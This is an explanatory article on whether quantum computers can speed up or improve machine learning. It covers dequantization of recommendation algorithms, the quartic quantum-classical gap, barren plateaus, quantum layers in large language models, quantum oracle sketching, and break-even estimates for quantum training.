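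This dealt with most of Aaronson's conditions. The output was what the user wanted, the matrix didn't need to be sparse or well conditioned, and the algorithm came with a data structure for loading the data. In his survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), John Preskill discusses it as a possible use of quantum computers in machine learning, but warns that there was no convincing argument that a classical computer couldn't do the same.

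Ewin Tang, an undergraduate whom Aaronson was advising, tried to supply that argument and failed. On 10 July 2018, a little over two years after the quantum algorithm appeared, she presented a classical algorithm that does the same task with only a polynomial slowdown, as *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) recounts. Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, uses the same data structure as Kerenidis and Prakash. A small matrix of scores shows why it helps:

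| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Sum of squares | Chance of picking the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 1/6 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100 | 2/3 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1/6 |

Ben's scores are twice Ana's, so there are only two types of user and the matrix has rank 2. The data structure stores a tree of sums for each row. Ana's tree has her squared scores 1, 4, 16 and 4 at the bottom, the pairwise sums 5 and 20 above them, and the total, 25, at the top. A quantum computer can use this tree to prepare a state with the amplitudes $(1,2,4,2)/5$. Measuring that state returns film 3 with probability 16/25, or 64 percent.

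A classical computer can get the same result by walking down the tree, a method called length-squared sampling. It goes right at the top with probability 20/25, then chooses film 3 with probability 16/20, which again gives 64 percent. Any memory that lets a quantum computer load the data in this way also lets a classical computer sample from them, and Tang argues that quantum algorithms that load data this way should always be compared with classical algorithms that can sample from the same data.

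Her algorithm first picks a limited number of rows and columns by length-squared sampling and finds the main patterns in the small matrix where they cross. This sampling picks rows with large entries more often, so the small matrix usually contains the patterns that matter. The number of rows needed depends on the rank and the accuracy, but not on the number of users.

Next, the computer has to compare the user's row with the sampled rows without reading any of them in full. The overlap of Ana's row with Cleo's is $1\times3+2\times4=11$. To estimate it, the computer samples a film from Ana's row and divides Cleo's score by Ana's. The result is 3 with probability 4 percent, 2 with probability 16 percent, and otherwise 0, which averages 0.44. Multiplying this average by 25, the sum of the squares of Ana's scores, gives 11. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy (relative to the lengths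 of the two rows) is the same for four films as for a million.

Finally, the computer combines the sampled rows with suitable weights and draws a product from the combination. It picks a candidate product from one of the rows and accepts it with a probability that depends on the size of its entry in the combined row. If the rows nearly cancel out, the computer rejects most candidates and this step becomes slow.

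Tang's result ended the claim of an exponential speedup, but it did not produce a practical recommendation system. Part of the running time she proved grows like the twelfth power of the rank. For 100 types of user, that is $10^{24}$, far more than the 100 million steps of the older method. She expected that others could greatly reduce the exponents. Both the quantum and classical algorithms also assume, unrealistically, that the service already knows a fixed fraction of all the preferences. Even 1 percent of a million products would be 10,000 ratings from each user.

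### Where classical sampling stops working

Finding a classical algorithm that removes most or all of a claimed quantum speedup is known as dequantization. After Tang's paper, she and others dequantized algorithms for principal component analysis (finding the main patterns in data), for low-rank linear systems and for much of the general framework behind quantum linear algebra. The cost of these classical algorithms depends on a quantity called the normalized Frobenius norm:

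$$\rho=\frac{\|A\|_F}{\|A\|}$$

Here $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $A$, and $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch any vector. $\rho^2$ is roughly the number of strong patterns in the matrix. For the film scores it is about 1.15, because the taste that Ana and Ben share is by far the strongest pattern. If $\rho$ stays small as the data grow, and the condition number and accuracy are also reasonable, quantum computers have no exponential advantage.

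Dequantization leaves the original quantum algorithm's advantage intact for sparse matrices of high rank. A matrix with $N$ rows and columns and condition number $\kappa$ has a $\rho^2$ of at least $N/\kappa^2$, which is ten million in the example with a billion equations. The best sampling methods take on the order of $\rho^4$ queries, here at least $10^{14}$, so conjugate gradients are much faster. The quantum algorithm's running time doesn't depend on $\rho$ for sparse matrices. Classical sampling methods also exist for sparse matrices, but Jaques and Rattew note that they only work when the polynomial applied to the matrix has a fixed degree, and solving equations takes a higher degree as the condition number rises.

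Sparse matrices of high rank are common in physics and engineering, where each point on a grid interacts only with its neighbours, but the weight matrices of large neural networks are usually dense. Some machine learning data, such as word counts for each document, are sparse, but the quantum computer needs access to a large stored table of them, so the argument about memory still applies.

### The fourth-power gap

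For dense matrices in quantum memory, the quantum algorithms take about $\rho$ queries. By 2023, better classical algorithms had cut the number of classical queries from $\rho^6$ to about $\rho^4$, and it was unclear whether they could reach $\rho^2$, which would leave only a quadratic quantum speedup. Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google have estimated that early error-corrected machines are unlikely to benefit from a quadratic speedup, because error correction is so slow, but that a fourth-power speedup is much more promising.

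Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, proved that classical algorithms cannot do better than $\rho^4$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They constructed dense linear systems with a fixed condition number on which every classical algorithm needs at least on the order of $\rho^4/\log\rho$ queries, while a quantum algorithm needs about $\rho$. They proved the same gap for several other tasks, including least squares and principal components. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof, which the researchers then checked and rewrote.

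The classical algorithm in this theorem has all of Tang's tools. It can look up any entry or the length of any row or column, and it can use length-squared sampling. The quantum algorithm can do the same things in superposition. Each algorithm only has to return one position in the solution vector, chosen with probability close to the square of the entry there.

The hard matrices contain an $n\times n$ block of entries that all have the same known size but unknown signs. Because the sizes are known, length-squared sampling reveals nothing new, and each classical query uncovers at most one sign. Many entries of the solution depend on a sum of all $n^2$ signs, each weighted by $+1/n$ or $-1/n$. If $n$ is 1,000, the sum of these million weighted signs is typically about 1 in size. After 10,000 queries, the known part is typically only about 0.1, which reveals little about which positions should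 come up more often. The algorithm has to read a large share of the signs, which number on the order of $\rho^4$. A quantum query applies all the signs at once, and amplitude amplification then extracts a sample in about $\rho$ rounds.

The theorem guarantees an advantage only in the number of queries. For a matrix of this kind with a million rows and columns, $\rho$ is about 1,000, so the quantum algorithm needs on the order of a thousand queries and the classical one up to a trillion. But someone first has to write the matrix's trillion entries into the quantum memory. The query count excludes this step, which takes about as much work as the whole classical computation. If each quantum query then needs an operation on every memory cell, a thousand queries take $10^{15}$ operations, more than the classical computer needs.

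A quantum computer could still be faster if the memory were passive and the user had to solve many systems with the same matrix, which would spread out the work of filling the memory. To keep the full speedup, each new $b$ would have to follow a simple formula, since loading a million arbitrary entries takes far longer than a thousand queries. With arbitrary entries, the quantum computer would need about a million steps, compared with about a trillion for a classical multiplication by the matrix, so the remaining gap would be roughly quadratic.

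The fourth power also applies to the worst case for classical computers, and matrices from real data may be easier. The theorem doesn't cover estimates of single numbers, which can be trivial even for these matrices. It also doesn't limit every quantum advantage. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a related family of systems with $N$ unknown signs for which a quantum algorithm needs only one query and a classical algorithm needs on the order of $N$.

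The nonlinear steps in a trained neural network make it a harder candidate for quantum speedup than its repeated use of the same matrices suggests. Between multiplications, the network applies a nonlinear function to every number in the vector. Quantum gates are linear, so they can't do this directly to amplitudes. Doing it classically would require a slow readout of the full vector at every layer.

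## Can quantum computers learn from data better than classical computers?

A quantum computer could still help AI without speeding up any existing method, if it learned more from the same data or needed less memory. Quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable gates, have shown no reliable benefit on ordinary data, even in four 2026 experiments that put them inside large pretrained models. Quantum oracle sketching, which Zhao and colleagues published in April 2026, provably needs far less memory than classical computers for some problems. But it saves no time over a classical computer that can store the data, and data storage does not limit AI training. The best-supported advantages are in learning from quantum experiments, which produce very different data from the text and images that AI developers use.

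### Training a quantum circuit

A quantum neural network, also known as a parameterised circuit, contains some gates that depend on the input and others that depend on adjustable parameters. The smallest example has one qubit, which starts at 0. One gate rotates it by an angle $x$, the input, and another rotates it by an angle $\theta$, the parameter. This gives the amplitudes

$$\left(\cos\frac{x+\theta}{2},\; \sin\frac{x+\theta}{2}\right)$$

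The user runs the circuit many times, counts each 0 as $+1$ and each 1 as $-1$, and takes the average as the output, which here is $\cos(x+\theta)$. Larger circuits take in many inputs and alternate trainable rotations with gates that entangle the qubits, so their outputs are sums and products of such waves.

Training means adjusting $\theta$ to reduce the error, which requires knowing how the output changes with $\theta$. Backpropagation relies on stored intermediate results, and a quantum computer can't record those without measuring the state, which disturbs it. The usual method is to run the circuit twice, once with $\theta$ a quarter turn higher and once with it a quarter turn lower. Half the difference between the two outputs is exactly the slope, here $-\sin(x+\theta)$.

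Estimating the gradient takes two circuits per parameter, and each circuit needs many runs because a run returns only a 0 or a 1. Estimating an average to within about 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs. A circuit with 1,000 parameters needs 20 million runs to process a single training example once, which takes about half an hour at 10,000 runs per second. Most researchers avoid this by training small circuits in classical simulation.

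### Why the gradients vanish

Large circuits have a worse problem, called a barren plateau. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that in many such circuits the slope is almost zero nearly everywhere, and shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows.

A simple circuit shows how it can happen. Rotate each of $n$ qubits by its own angle, measure them all, and record $+1$ if the number of 1s is even and $-1$ if it is odd. The average result is

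$$\cos\theta_1\,\cos\theta_2\cdots\cos\theta_n$$

The slope with respect to any one angle is also a product of $n$ sines and cosines. If the angles start at random values, the square of the slope averages $2^{-n}$. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. To detect a slope that small and learn which way to adjust the angle, the user needs about $10^{15}$ runs, which would take more than 3,000 years at 10,000 runs per second.

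The choice of measurement caused the problem in this example. If the user instead reads each qubit separately and averages the results, a typical slope is about 0.014, which takes only about 5,000 runs to detect. But barren plateaus have other causes. Deep circuits with random settings spread their amplitudes so evenly that almost any measurement gives an average near zero, and hardware noise has a similar effect. Even when the slopes are large enough to detect, some circuits have exponentially many poor solutions where training can get stuck.

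The known ways to avoid barren plateaus tend to make the circuit easy for a classical computer to simulate. Suppose a circuit has 50 qubits but only three layers of gates between neighbours, and the user reads one qubit at a time. At most six qubits can affect each reading, so a classical computer can simulate it by tracking only 64 amplitudes.

In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues examined the main families of circuits that provably have no barren plateaus. In each case they found that the relevant part of the computation uses only a small part of the exponentially large space of possible states, which a classical computer can usually simulate. Sometimes the classical computer first needs measurements from a quantum computer, but training itself doesn't require one. The pattern is strong, but it hasn't been proven for every circuit. A circuit with barren plateaus might still be trainable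 from a well-chosen starting point, and such a circuit could be hard to simulate.

A classical computer can also imitate some circuits without simulating them. The way a circuit encodes its input determines which wave frequencies can appear in the output. A classical program can randomly sample those frequencies and fit their weights by ordinary regression. *Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this method to work, which also narrow down where a quantum advantage could remain.

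Tests on small problems have been discouraging as well. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu compared 12 popular quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 data sets that required sorting examples into two classes. The classical models did better overall, without special tuning. The quantum models often did as well or better with their entanglement removed, so their quantum features were probably not what made them work. The simulated circuits were small, and larger ones might behave differently, but the study is a good reason to distrust papers that compare a carefully tuned quantum model with a weak classical one.

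### Quantum layers inside large models

In 2026 several groups put small quantum circuits into much larger pretrained models. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua et al., 2026) replaced eight of the 48 blocks of the language model Qwen3-30B with 32 circuits of eight qubits each, plus some classical processing. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh et al., 2026) added two-qubit circuits to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams include researchers from the company Multiverse Computing.

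The other two experiments used smaller models. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues at the companies IonQ and QuantumBasel, 2026) used a quantum circuit as the final step of a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?* (Syfullah and Khalil, 2026) tried simulated circuits at eight places in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images.

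The table gives the main result of each experiment. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Model and parameters | Quantum part | Result | Classical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion | Replaces eight blocks | Perplexity within about 1 percent of the original model | A classical network with as many parameters as the quantum module is usually a few percent better |
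| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,024 two-qubit circuits | Perplexity falls from 8.877 to 8.752 | 8.585 with an unrestricted matrix, which has 2,730 times as many added parameters |
| Sentence model, about 110 million | Final classifier | About 24 percent fewer errors | Best of the classical classifiers tested |
| LLaVA-OneVision, with a language model of 0.5 billion | One eight-qubit layer | 80.7 percent accuracy | 79.0 percent with LoRA, a standard method that trains few parameters |

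None of the four experiments showed that a quantum computer made training or using a model faster.

Nothing suggests that the Qwen3 module, which replaces about five billion parameters with 145,281, needed quantum effects to work. Amoussou and colleagues got better perplexity when they switched off the gates that entangle the qubits, and also when they froze the circuits at random settings instead of training them. They ran these controls only once or twice, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The module more likely worked because large language models are redundant. Other researchers have deleted whole blocks from them with surprisingly little loss. Amoussou and colleagues don't claim a quantum advantage, and describe the project as a test of whether anyone can build and run such a hybrid.

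In the Llama experiment, each circuit in effect multiplies four numbers by a small matrix. A classical chip can do all 1,024 multiplications in far less than a millisecond. On IBM's quantum computer they took 3 minutes and 6 seconds for a single token (a word or part of one), and a full sequence took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. Aizpurua and colleagues trained the circuits classically, and the 8.752 in the table comes from a noiseless classical calculation. Larger circuits helped more in noiseless calculations, but noise is a serious obstacle. In tests with a smaller language model, the noise expected from three-qubit circuits raised perplexity 35-fold and made the text incoherent.

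Aizpurua and colleagues argue that bigger circuits will eventually save memory. A ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 adjustable angles can represent a matrix that would otherwise take about 524,000 parameters. However, a classical computer can store the same 2,000 angles and simulate the ten qubits, so this saving doesn't require quantum hardware. Only circuits too large to simulate would require it, and those are the most likely to suffer from barren plateaus.

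The gains in the other two experiments are small enough to be luck. The difference between 80.7 and 79.0 percent is about 19 questions out of 1,097. When retraining the whole model, Syfullah and Khalil tried 16 combinations of circuit and position for the added layer and trained each only once. The best of 16 runs will usually look good even if the quantum layer does nothing useful. They also didn't test a small classical layer in the same position, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the layer being quantum.

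Knitter and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on 250 examples. If the best classical one made 25 errors, a classifier with 24 percent fewer would make 19. Their more novel claim is that the quantum computer uses less energy than a classical one from about 34 qubits upwards, an estimate based on measurements with 10 to 28 qubits. But the classical computer in this comparison simulates the same circuit exactly, which isn't necessary for sorting film reviews. An ordinary classifier can do that with very little energy.

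### Quantum oracle sketching

Quantum oracle sketching lets existing quantum algorithms, such as the one for solving linear equations, query ordinary data in superposition without a quantum memory. It doesn't involve training a circuit.

Suppose a function $f$ assigns 0 or 1 to each of $N$ inputs, and random samples arrive one at a time, each consisting of an input $x$ and its value $f(x)$. The aim is to build a query like the one in Deutsch's problem, which flips the sign of an amplitude wherever $f(x)=1$. When a sample with $f(x)=1$ arrives, the machine turns the amplitude of that $x$ by a small angle,

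$$\frac{\pi N}{M}$$

where $M$ is the total number of samples, and then discards the sample. If $f(x)=0$, it does nothing. Each input comes up about $M/N$ times, so by the end the amplitudes with $f(x)=1$ have turned through about $\pi$, or half a circle, which flips their sign.

With 4 inputs and 400 samples, each turn is 1.8 degrees. An input that comes up 100 times turns through 180 degrees, while one that comes up 91 times turns through only about 164. These deviations shrink as $M$ grows, with a typical size proportional to $\sqrt{N/M}$. Since an angle is about as likely to be too large as too small, most of the error averages out, and what remains is proportional to $N/M$. The method works because each sample affects only one amplitude. With more general rotations, the error could be proportional to $N^2/M$, and the method would then need so many samples that it would have no advantage.

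A quantum algorithm that makes $Q$ queries can tolerate only a fraction $1/Q$ of its total error $\varepsilon$ in each. Each query therefore takes about $NQ/\varepsilon$ samples, and the whole algorithm takes about

$$\frac{NQ^2}{\varepsilon}$$

samples, which Zhao and colleagues prove is the best possible scaling. Take a million inputs, 100 queries and an error of 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the quantum computer needs $10^{11}$ samples but only 20 qubits to number the inputs, plus a few helpers. A classical computer would see every input at least once within about 14 million samples and could store all the answers in a million bits. The quantum computer uses about 7,000 times as many samples in order to save about 120 kilobytes.

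Getting results out also takes repeated work, because measuring the final state destroys it, and the machine has to process more samples to make each new copy. Zhao and colleagues use these measurements to build a small classical model, which can then make any number of predictions without the quantum computer. This works for tasks such as linear classification, where each prediction depends on only a few features. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) proves for a related problem that no encoding can avoid destroying the state. Over a wide range, answering $m$ questions from one stored quantum state takes a number of qubits roughly proportional to $m$, unless fresh data arrive in between.

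### Why a classical computer needs more memory

The theorems cover three tasks: solving linear equations, sorting examples into two classes, and finding the main pattern in a data set. For each task, the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem size $N$, which is the number of equations or features. A classical computer given the same number of samples fails on some data sets even if its memory grows like $N^{0.99}$.

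The proof is about how much information a machine can carry forward. Zhao and colleagues design a problem in which each useful piece of information is scattered over a block of about $N$ noisy samples, so the machine has to combine notes from one block with data from the next. A memory of $S$ bits can carry at most $S$ bits across each boundary between blocks. After $M$ samples there have been about $M/N$ boundaries, so the machine has gathered at most about $SM/N$ bits. If a classical algorithm needs $Q_C$ queries to solve the underlying problem, then $SM/N$ must be at least about $Q_C$. Giving the classical machine the quantum computer's number of samples, $M=NQ^2$, leads to

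$$S \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{Q_C}{Q^2}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".

A quadratic speedup in queries therefore does not guarantee any saving in memory. In Grover's search, $Q_C$ is about $N$ and $Q$ is about $\sqrt N$, so the bound is a constant. A slightly better speedup hardly helps at practical sizes. If $Q=N^{0.49}$ and $Q_C=N$, the bound is $N^{0.02}$, which is less than 2 for a trillion inputs. For their main theorems, Zhao and colleagues use Forrelation, which is in effect the problem of deciding whether one function matches the Fourier transform of another. A quantum computer can solve it with a fixed number of queries, while a classical one needs nearly $N$.

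A fourth-power gap lies between these cases and would give a memory bound that grows as $Q^2$. Zhao and colleagues suggest that problems that lost their exponential speedup to dequantization, such as recommendation systems, might still have a large quantum advantage in memory.

The result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard, and it holds however long the classical machine runs between samples. Even *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint framed as a critique, describes the argument as unconditional. Voronova explains that one earlier quantum memory advantage, for a problem about dividing up networks, disappears if the data arrive in random order instead of the worst possible order. Zhao and colleagues' result avoids this weakness because their proofs already assume random samples.

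Another theorem covers data that keep changing while the rule to be learned stays roughly the same. In this setting, a classical machine with too little memory needs more samples than any fixed power of $N$, because it can't combine old and new data quickly enough.

However, the hard data sets in these proofs are constructed by hiding a Forrelation problem inside a set of equations or a classification task. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on every data set that meets certain conditions, such as having few nonzero entries per row, and that any classical algorithm with the same guarantee must also handle the hard cases. This is correct, but people who classify film reviews don't need a program that works on every possible data set. The theorems don't rule out a small classical program that does well on real reviews.

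### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues compared quantum and classical methods on real data, using IMDb film reviews and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. They gave the classical programs less and less memory by randomly merging words or genes into a limited number of groups, and recorded how accuracy fell. They report that the quantum method reaches the full accuracy with fewer than 60 logical qubits, while classical programs need ten thousand to a million times as much memory. They found similar results with newsgroup posts and potential drug compounds.

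For classification, with $N$ examples, $D$ features and at most $s$ nonzero entries in any row or column, the number of qubits is

$$2\lceil\log_2(N+2D)\rceil+\lceil\log_2(s+1)\rceil+4$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, take 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words, the commonest of which appears in 30,000 reviews. This gives $36+15+4=55$ qubits.

These accuracies for the quantum computer are those of the exact solution, which Zhao and colleagues calculated classically. They have proved that the quantum algorithm converges to this solution given enough samples, but nobody ran it to get the accuracies, even in simulation, because the circuits are too large. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, the lead author's post on Quantum Frontiers, says that they "validated" the advantages on real data, but the paper's own phrase, "provide evidence", is more accurate.

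The factor of a million comes from comparing the quantum method with programs that store the whole data set. Streaming programs are a fairer comparison because, like the quantum method, they discard each sample after use. The claimed factor for these is ten thousand, which seems too high. A simple streaming program keeps one number per feature and, with no merging, it also eventually reaches the exact solution. The drug data have 100,000 features, so the program needs about 100,000 numbers, roughly 2,000 times the number of qubits.

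The classical programs were also general-purpose. Zhao and colleagues tested two that learn which features matter and store those more carefully. These improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at medium memory sizes, but still needed thousands of stored numbers to match the exact solution. Zhao and colleagues left programs designed for a particular kind of data to future work. Such programs could do much better, since people who know a subject can often discard most of the features in advance.

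Comparing logical qubits with stored numbers also leaves out the hardware each one requires. In a surface code of distance 27, 60 logical qubits require about 87,000 physical qubits. The 100,000 numbers for the drug data take up 400 kilobytes, a tiny part of a phone's memory. The classical computers that control the qubits and decode their errors would probably need more than 400 kilobytes.

### Time and hardware

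Zhao and colleagues make claims about real data only for memory use, and say that a naive estimate from their theorems gives impractical numbers of samples. For example, the quantum computer may need on the order of 100 million repetitions to classify a review that is very close to the boundary between positive and negative. The classical streaming programs came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes over the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory should in theory take a comparable time, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster.

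The running time also limits how much memory the method can save. In the blog post, the lead author writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, though only with "universe-scale datasets and processing time". At a million samples per second, a quantum computer would process about $3\times10^{13}$ samples in a year. If each sample took ten bytes, a classical computer could store them all in about 300 terabytes, or roughly a dozen large hard drives. To save more memory than that, the quantum computer would have to run faster or longer. Many of the operations could in principle run in parallel, which would raise the limit but require more qubits.

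*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what it would take to run the method. The quantum state has to last until the whole stream has arrived, and each new sample has to change a computation that is already running. Most current quantum computers instead accept a complete program, run it and return the results. A classical computer could collect the samples first and turn them into a fixed circuit, but it would then have to store that circuit, and the proven memory advantage would no longer apply.

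Markidis tested this second version on made-up DNA sequences. The task was to find another sequence with the same ancestor. In ideal simulations, the method was right 99 percent of the time after sampling 8,192 short stretches of DNA, about half the number in the data. This suggests useful answers may need far fewer samples than an accurate query does.

The circuits were still far too long for current machines. In a smaller test with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, the direct circuit had about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples reduced this to between 398,000 and 917,000, which is more than 160 times as many as in IBM's experiment with 70 logical qubits. A design with spare qubits should need far fewer gates per sample, but even 20 gates for each of $10^{11}$ samples would total two trillion.

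According to the blog post, these applications will probably arrive before code-breaking because they need fewer logical qubits. But the error rate matters too. A program with two trillion gates needs a logical error rate well below one in a trillion, whereas recent plans for code-breaking involve only several billion of the most resource-intensive gates.

### Is memory for data a bottleneck in AI?

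Training a large language model takes enormous amounts of memory, but storing the data is a small part of the problem. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The training program already reads the tokens in small batches, and after each batch it keeps the updated model but not the tokens.

AI developers are short of fast memory for the model. During training, a model with a trillion parameters needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. These 16 terabytes have to be stored close to the processors, and moving them takes much of the training time. Quantum oracle sketching compresses a calculation's input data and works best when the result is small. A measurement of 60 qubits yields at most 60 bits, so reading out a trillion arbitrary 16-bit parameters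 would take more than 250 billion runs, each with fresh samples.

The method also learns only linear rules so far. The lead author writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. He hopes that people will find better methods by trial and error once they have large quantum computers, as they did in deep learning. That is possible, but the theorems offer little evidence for it.

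Large scientific experiments are a more natural use. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces petabytes of data per hour, and its operators keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. A small quantum computer could in theory learn from every event, but it would have to process the data as fast as the detectors produce it, which classical chips already struggle to do.

### Learning from quantum experiments

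Quantum computers have a much clearer advantage when the data are quantum states, for example from a sensor or a sample of material. A conventional experiment measures each state as it arrives, while a quantum computer can store several copies and measure them together, which reveals things that separate measurements can't.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a qubit tends to be 0 or 1, and which it would tend to be if a Hadamard gate were applied first. Measuring one property disturbs the other. With two copies, the experimenter can instead measure whether the copies agree on each property. These two measurements don't disturb each other, because the conflicts on the two copies cancel. If the average result for a single copy is $r$, counting 0 as $+1$ and 1 as $-1$, the average agreement is $r^2$, which gives the size of $r$ but not its sign.

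For $n$ qubits there are $4^n$ such properties. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that an experimenter who measures copies in pairs can estimate the size of any of them with a number of copies roughly proportional to $n$, whereas measuring one copy at a time can take exponentially many. They demonstrated a large advantage in experiments with up to 40 qubits on a noisy Google processor. The advantage is in the number of experiments needed, and a faster classical computer can't remove it because it comes from the physics of measurement.

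The advantage requires access to the quantum states themselves. Once someone has measured the copies of a state one by one and recorded the results, a quantum computer can no longer compare the copies. Nearly all AI training data, including text, photographs and most scientific measurements, is already recorded in this way.

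## Would a quantum computer train a large AI model faster in practice?

No method known by late 2026 would let a quantum computer train a large AI model faster than classical chips can. Error-corrected operations are so slow that a quantum computer is faster only if its algorithm needs vastly fewer of them, and a quadratic speedup is almost never enough. The most ambitious proposal for training neural networks would give an exponential speedup. But in November 2026 a group in Munich estimated that it would be faster than ordinary training only for models with about $10^{21}$ parameters, which would take trillions of years to train.

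### The break-even calculation

The crossover point is the problem size or running time beyond which the quantum computer finishes first. It depends on the speed of each machine and the size of the speedup. Take some round numbers, chosen purely for illustration. A quantum step takes a millisecond, a classical step takes a nanosecond, and 10,000 classical processors share the work perfectly. If the classical algorithm needs $N$ steps and the quantum one needs $\sqrt N$, they finish together when

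$$\sqrt N \times 10^{-3}\text{ s} = \frac{N \times 10^{-9}\text{ s}}{10^4}$$

This gives $N=10^{20}$. At that size, the quantum computer takes $10^{10}$ steps, or about 116 days, and the classical computers are faster on any smaller problem. With a fourth-power speedup, the quantum computer needs only $N^{1/4}$ steps and breaks even after about two seconds.

More generally, let $t_Q$ and $t_C$ be the times per quantum and classical step, $P$ the number of classical processors, and $k$ the degree of the speedup, which is 2 for a quadratic one. The break-even time is

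$$T^* = t_Q\left(\frac{P\,t_Q}{t_C}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

For a quadratic speedup, the break-even time grows with the square of $t_Q$, because slower steps lengthen the run and increase the problem size needed to break even. It also grows in proportion to the number of classical processors, so using 10,000 processors instead of one delays break-even 10,000-fold. With a fourth-power speedup, the delay is only about 22-fold.

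In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues put realistic values into this formula. They estimated that a Toffoli gate on a superconducting machine takes about 170 microseconds. In their most favourable case, a step uses only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on a classical processor. Their more realistic case is simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes and gradually getting stricter about which ones to keep. A step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the classical one.

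| Speedup | Classical processors | Break-even, 100-gate step | Break-even, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic | 1 million | 280 years | 880,000 years |
| Fourth-power | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| Fourth-power | 1,000 | 14 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Fourth-power | 1 million | 2.3 minutes | 4.9 hours |

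Nobody expects a fourth-power speedup for simulated annealing, so the last three entries in that column only show how much the degree matters.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) similarly compares a hypothetical quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates, to one specialised chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. The chip does about 550 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the quantum computer about 10,500. Meta trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters in 21 days on 2,048 A100s. At 10,500 multiplications per second, the same arithmetic would take about 800 billion years, so the quantum computer would need a very different algorithm to train the model faster.

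Hoefler and his co-authors then calculated how much arithmetic each step could contain if the quantum computer had to break even within a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, which is less than a single operation. With a fourth-power speedup, it is 2.8 million multiplications. A language model does about one multiplication per parameter for every token, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 350,000 times that many to process a single token. Hoefler and his co-authors conclude that many current quantum approaches to machine learning training have no practical advantage in the foreseeable future. Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions about Grover's search and about lattice problems in cryptography, according to *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

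### How much does newer hardware help?

The experiments of 2024 to 2026 greatly reduced error rates, but the break-even time depends on gate speed. Lower error rates help somewhat, because they allow a smaller code distance, and the time for a Toffoli gate is proportional to that distance. Babbush and colleagues assumed a distance of 30. Halving it would halve the gate time and cut the break-even time for a quadratic speedup to a quarter, from 880 years to 220.

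Larger gains require much faster gates. Babbush and colleagues calculate that, against 1,000 classical processors, gates ten times faster would cut the break-even time in the annealing example to 8.8 years, and gates a hundred times faster to 32 days. Gates a thousand times faster would cut it to 7.7 hours, but the team thinks that speed would probably require a breakthrough. Trapped-ion machines hold the record for low error rates, but Babbush and colleagues put the machines' Toffoli gates at about 17 milliseconds, a hundred times slower, which makes the break-even time for a quadratic speedup 10,000 times longer.

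*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, says current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform elementary operations faster than classical hardware. Classical chips also keep improving. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as the A100.

A better algorithm can change the estimated crossover time more than better hardware. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) studies how to sample the low-energy states of a system of randomly coupled magnets. Classical programs do this by repeatedly proposing a change and then accepting or rejecting it. Earlier quantum versions used the same proposals and gained a quadratic speedup. The new method generates the proposals by simulating a quantum system, which raises the speedup in queries to about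 the sixth power and cuts the estimated crossover time from about 1,000 years to less than a day. The paper infers this speedup from systems of three to ten magnets, so it may not hold at useful sizes. The result is about sampling and doesn't carry over to gradient descent, but it is a reason not to treat quadratic speedups as a permanent limit.

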